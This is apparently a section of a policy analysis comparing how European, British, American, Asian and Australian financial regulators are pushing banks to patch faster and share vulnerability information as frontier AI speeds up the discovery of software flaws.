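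Most of what governments are asking banks to do is not new, but the requests about banks' own AI agents are a partial exception. Crisanto and colleagues want banks to list their agents, log what they do, limit which systems they can reach, require a person's approval for important actions and have a reliable way to stop them. By October, US and European regulators were examining banks' agents and safeguards (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Banks Are Embracing AI*). Later that month, attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools in the theft from the exchange, which suggests that the regulators' scrutiny was justified.

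### The ECB's letter

On 7 July, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan. Each plan has to set out concrete measures, the money and staff for them, who is responsible and when the work will be done.

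In the short term, the letter asks banks to patch faster and on a larger scale, improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers can keep up. It asks them to start with anything outsiders can reach over the internet. The longer-term work includes replacing old systems, dividing networks and practising recovery. Buch bases the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on financial firms' computer systems, so the letter adds a deadline but no new legal duty.

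The letter suggests that the board revisit its risk limits, including how often the bank patches, and that contracts with suppliers reflect the need for emergency changes. Suppose a bank's policy allows 14 days to install a critical patch, and its contract with a cloud company allows 30. The bank might cut its own limit to three days for internet-facing machines and negotiate the same limit with the cloud company. It would then have to check whether it has enough staff to meet the new limit. Its annex also tells banks to assume that intruders will get past their outer defences, and to rehearse attacks that use zero-days or come through a supplier.

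Each bank's supervisory team will discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB will compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. Buch tells banks to address unresolved findings from earlier inspections without delay, which matters because the ECB had found weaknesses at most of the banks.

The letter offers some relief in return. The ECB moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and may adjust inspections or let a bank postpone less urgent repairs. The delay helps because the people who answer such questionnaires are often the ones a bank needs for the repairs.

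*ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, a Reuters report by Canepa, calls the ECB's approach more prescriptive than that of other major central banks. That is true of the paperwork, but the ECB's letter doesn't say how quickly a bank must install a patch. A single deadline for every system would be easy to enforce, but it could push banks to change a ledger as hastily as a public website. Letting each bank set its own deadlines avoids that problem but relies on supervisors to reject plans that are too slow.

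The PHP patches also came out ten days before the plans were due, and the Binance theft happened two days before. But the letter asked banks to act immediately as well as plan, so the deadline didn't justify waiting.

Smaller banks and other financial firms did not receive this letter. For them, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) jointly issued the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), which describes steps that firms "may implement" under existing law. Crisanto and colleagues report that Germany's regulator, BaFin, has gone further by creating a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, each on a single topic. These take far less time than a full inspection, so BaFin can check how banks handled a particular flaw while it still matters.

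### Britain's advice without edicts

Britain acted earlier but set no public deadline. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. According to Scottish Financial News' *FCA, BoE and Treasury sharpen expectations on frontier AI risk*, the statement asked firms to assess and fix flaws "more rapidly, more frequently and at scale" and to be ready when outsiders report many flaws at once. The FCA's published text also says firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with an attack.

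The statement introduced no new requirements, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) warns firms not to dismiss it. It expects regulators to judge firms' controls against a more serious threat. A patching process that satisfied a supervisor in 2025 could therefore fail in 2026 under the same rules.

The most specific British advice comes from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a voluntary body of banks, insurers, market operators and the authorities, co-chaired by a Bank of England executive. In guidance published in June, the group's AI taskforce said it expects the time for repairs to fall from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. Firms don't have to follow the guidance, but supervisors can now use a standard that the industry helped to write when they judge whether a bank is too slow.

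In September, the FCA published what it had learned from talking to firms, again without new rules or guidance, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Firms said AI was improving their ability to find and analyse flaws. But Crisanto and colleagues highlight the finding that discovery was speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond.

The British regulators gave more detail on 19 November, when they opened a formal consultation on cyber resilience and published separate, non-binding practices for AI. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that in the AI practices, the regulators recommend "exposure management", which means watching continuously for any weakness an attacker could use, including wrong settings, instead of checking for flaws every month or quarter. They advise firms to start with systems that face the internet and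 work inwards.

The regulators also encourage automatic patching, especially hot patching, which updates a program without stopping it. This lets a bank install a patch without waiting for a quiet time such as Saturday night. But the bank still has to test the patch, and many old systems can't be updated while they run.

In the practices, the regulators are cautious about using AI for defence. A model can give different results when it checks the same system twice, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is sound. They also say that access to advanced AI doesn't automatically improve a firm's defences.

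In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. 64% said awareness of frontier AI had most increased management's attention to patching and handling flaws. The advice has apparently reached managers, but the survey didn't measure whether they fixed more flaws. The FCA received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in all but one month of the previous five years, though October was also the month of the PHP flaws and may not be typical.

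Andrew Bailey defended the lighter approach on the day of the ECB's letter. He called the ECB's warning sensible but told reporters that the Bank of England's work was "not about issuing edicts", Canepa reports. He wanted to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. This can work well in London, where a few large firms dominate and already know their supervisors, but it is less likely to reach small lenders that don't take part.

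At the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council on 2 December, the Bank later also urged financial firms to move towards post-quantum cryptography, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). Buch's letter also says that this work must start now and that banks will receive a separate letter about it.

### A lighter touch in the United States

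*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that US bank regulators had set no formal expectations by late May, more than seven weeks after the Treasury meeting with bank chiefs in April. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had called on supervisors to follow developments and talk regularly with banks of all sizes. In June, she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws, including in banking. She also wanted banks to have the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit their business.

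In July, Bowman spoke of "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI. Canepa contrasts this with the ECB's letter, but the two were partly about different things. Bowman was discussing how banks use AI, while Buch was discussing how to stop attackers who use it. A supervisor could be relaxed about a chatbot that summarises meetings and strict about an unpatched web server without contradicting itself. Still, the Fed has not asked banks for anything like the plans the ECB requested, so a US bank has more freedom to decide what to fix first and less outside pressure to fix it soon.

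Banks licensed in New York have more guidance. The state's financial regulator has set out extra measures for periods of heightened cyber threat, which it says the release of frontier models could cause.

### How Gold Eagle is meant to work

The most unusual American measure offers help through a clearing house for software flaws. An executive order of 2 June directed three departments to create it "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the text quoted in McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*. The government launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

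If three banks and a cloud company find the same flaw in an open-source database and don't coordinate, the database's maintainers get four reports and have to work out that they describe one problem. With Gold Eagle, the companies send their findings to a single intake platform, which Carnegie Mellon University helped to build. Staff remove the duplicates and confirm that the flaw is real. Engineers from industry and government then decide how urgent it is and work on a fix. The clearing house distributes the information and the patch to those who need them. It also coordinates the search for flaws, so that four companies don't pay to scan the same code.

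This could reduce the load on maintainers and ease the underinvestment in finding shared flaws that worries Aldasoro and colleagues.

Gold Eagle was partly running when it was launched in July. The White House (2026) said the program had begun to take in flaws and rank them, but gave no figures for either. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that administrators were still building a system to send out the findings without leaking them. That is a serious gap, because banks benefit only when they receive the findings.

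Gold Eagle's legal basis was also uncertain. A senior official told reporters that it depended on a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information, which was due to expire in September, and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law. The law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, so without it many company lawyers would probably advise against taking part.

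*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cyber security lawyer's warning that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. If a bank reports a flaw in its own payment system and takes three months to fix it, a customer who loses money in the second month could use the report as evidence that the bank knew. Banks may therefore report flaws in shared software but not in their own systems. That would limit the damage to the scheme, since other firms most need to know about the shared flaws.

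SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the clearing house coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. At the launch, the government also hadn't said how it would protect the clearing house's data. A collection of unpatched flaws in critical software would be one of the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal.

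Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Analysts cited in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) asked whether it could get flaws fixed as well as found. Anthropic's experience with open-source projects suggests that this is the right question. Gold Eagle's engineers could relieve the busiest people in the process by writing patches, but they will add to the backlog if they mostly forward reports.

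### Sharing what the models find

Several authorities in Asia and Australia have focused on getting firms to share information. Hong Kong's task force brings together public and private experts to share intelligence about threats. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is also developing a new test of how well banks respond to and recover from an attack. Singapore's central bank set up a task force with the country's banking association to share ways of using AI for defence. Japan's working group includes technology companies as well as banks, government agencies and the central bank, so banks can report patch problems directly to some of the firms that write the patches.

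The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, made the most specific request. It encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learn, including information about flaws, with those without it. This is an easy way to spread some of the benefit of restricted access. A bank with the model can tell its competitors which kinds of flaw are most common, how many findings are false alarms and how many engineers the repairs need, without revealing a flaw that attackers could use. But APRA only encouraged sharing, and a bank that spent millions looking for flaws may not want to help its rivals for free.

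APRA also warned on 24 June that another country's decision could cut off access to AI. The warning came 12 days after the US export order on Anthropic's newest models.

### Are faster versions of old rules enough?

Critics can point out that some of the old rules contribute to the delay, since supervisors want faster patches but also require banks to test and approve changes carefully. Buch answers that banks should have arrangements for rapid changes based on risk, "while maintaining operational stability". For example, a bank could agree in advance which tests it may skip when attackers are already using a flaw in a public web server, which would save days of argument in an emergency. However, the letter doesn't specify what a bank should do when speed and stability conflict. Managers will keep patching late if they expect more criticism for an outage than for a delay.

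Small banks have a different problem, which is a shortage of staff to install patches. If 40 critical patches arrive each week and each takes two hours of staff time, the work takes 80 hours, or two people working full time. A bank with 200 IT staff can spare several times that many people if its larger network requires it, but at a bank with three IT staff, two people are two-thirds of the department.

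Supervisors say they scale their demands to a bank's size and complexity. That reduces the paperwork, but attackers don't adjust their attacks in the same way. The US executive order is more practical. It gives eligible operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, wider access to the government's cyber security tools, though banks still need someone to run them, even if the tools are free.

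Supervisors have the least power over the companies that make the software. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

Buch's letter says banks remain "fully accountable" for risks from the IT services they outsource, and should find out whether their suppliers are ready for faster patching. This gives banks a reason to write patching deadlines into their contracts. A large bank may get suppliers to agree, but a small one can't dictate terms to Microsoft, and nobody has a contract with the volunteers who maintain an open-source library.

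EU authorities have some direct power over the technology companies they designate under DORA as critical to finance. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service. But moving a bank off its main cloud provider could cause the disruption that supervisors want to prevent, so the threat isn't very credible. Publishing how long each supplier takes to patch serious flaws might put more pressure on suppliers, because banks could compare them before buying.

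The call for quicker answers is easier to meet. Britain's formal consultation closes on 26 February 2027, and final guidance will take longer. By then, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra may be available. This favours informal advice, though critics might call it weak, because regulators could publish their AI practices in November without a consultation. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, said that "Our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good practice looks like. But the advice is voluntary, and the well-run firms that need it least are the most likely to follow it.

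### How to tell whether the measures work

The ECB's comparison of action plans will show what banks intend to do, but supervisors need to measure results to find out whether banks are safer. The time to patch is an obvious place to start, but an average can hide the danger. If a bank patches 95 of its 100 internet-facing servers in one day and the other five in 60 days, the average is about four days, but an attacker has two months to find one of the five. Supervisors should therefore ask when the bank patched its last exposed machine. They should also separate the delay at the supplier from the delay at the bank.

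They should also count how many urgent patches cause outages. If a bank cuts its patching time from 14 days to two but its systems fail twice as often, customers may be no better off. If patching time and outages both fall, the bank has improved its testing as well as its speed.

Recovery tests can show how quickly a bank could resume service after an attack, which patching figures can't. A supervisor could tell a bank, without warning, to treat its main payment database as corrupted, and time how long it takes to make correct payments again from a clean copy. The test should include the bank's suppliers and should sometimes involve several banks at once. The Bank of England's 2027 test and Hong Kong's new framework could provide this evidence. The ECB could repeat its 2024 exercise to see whether the same banks recover faster.

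The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of success, because it also rises when banks detect or report more of them. For Gold Eagle, the most useful figures would be the share of reported flaws it gets fixed and the time between a flaw being reported and banks installing the patch.
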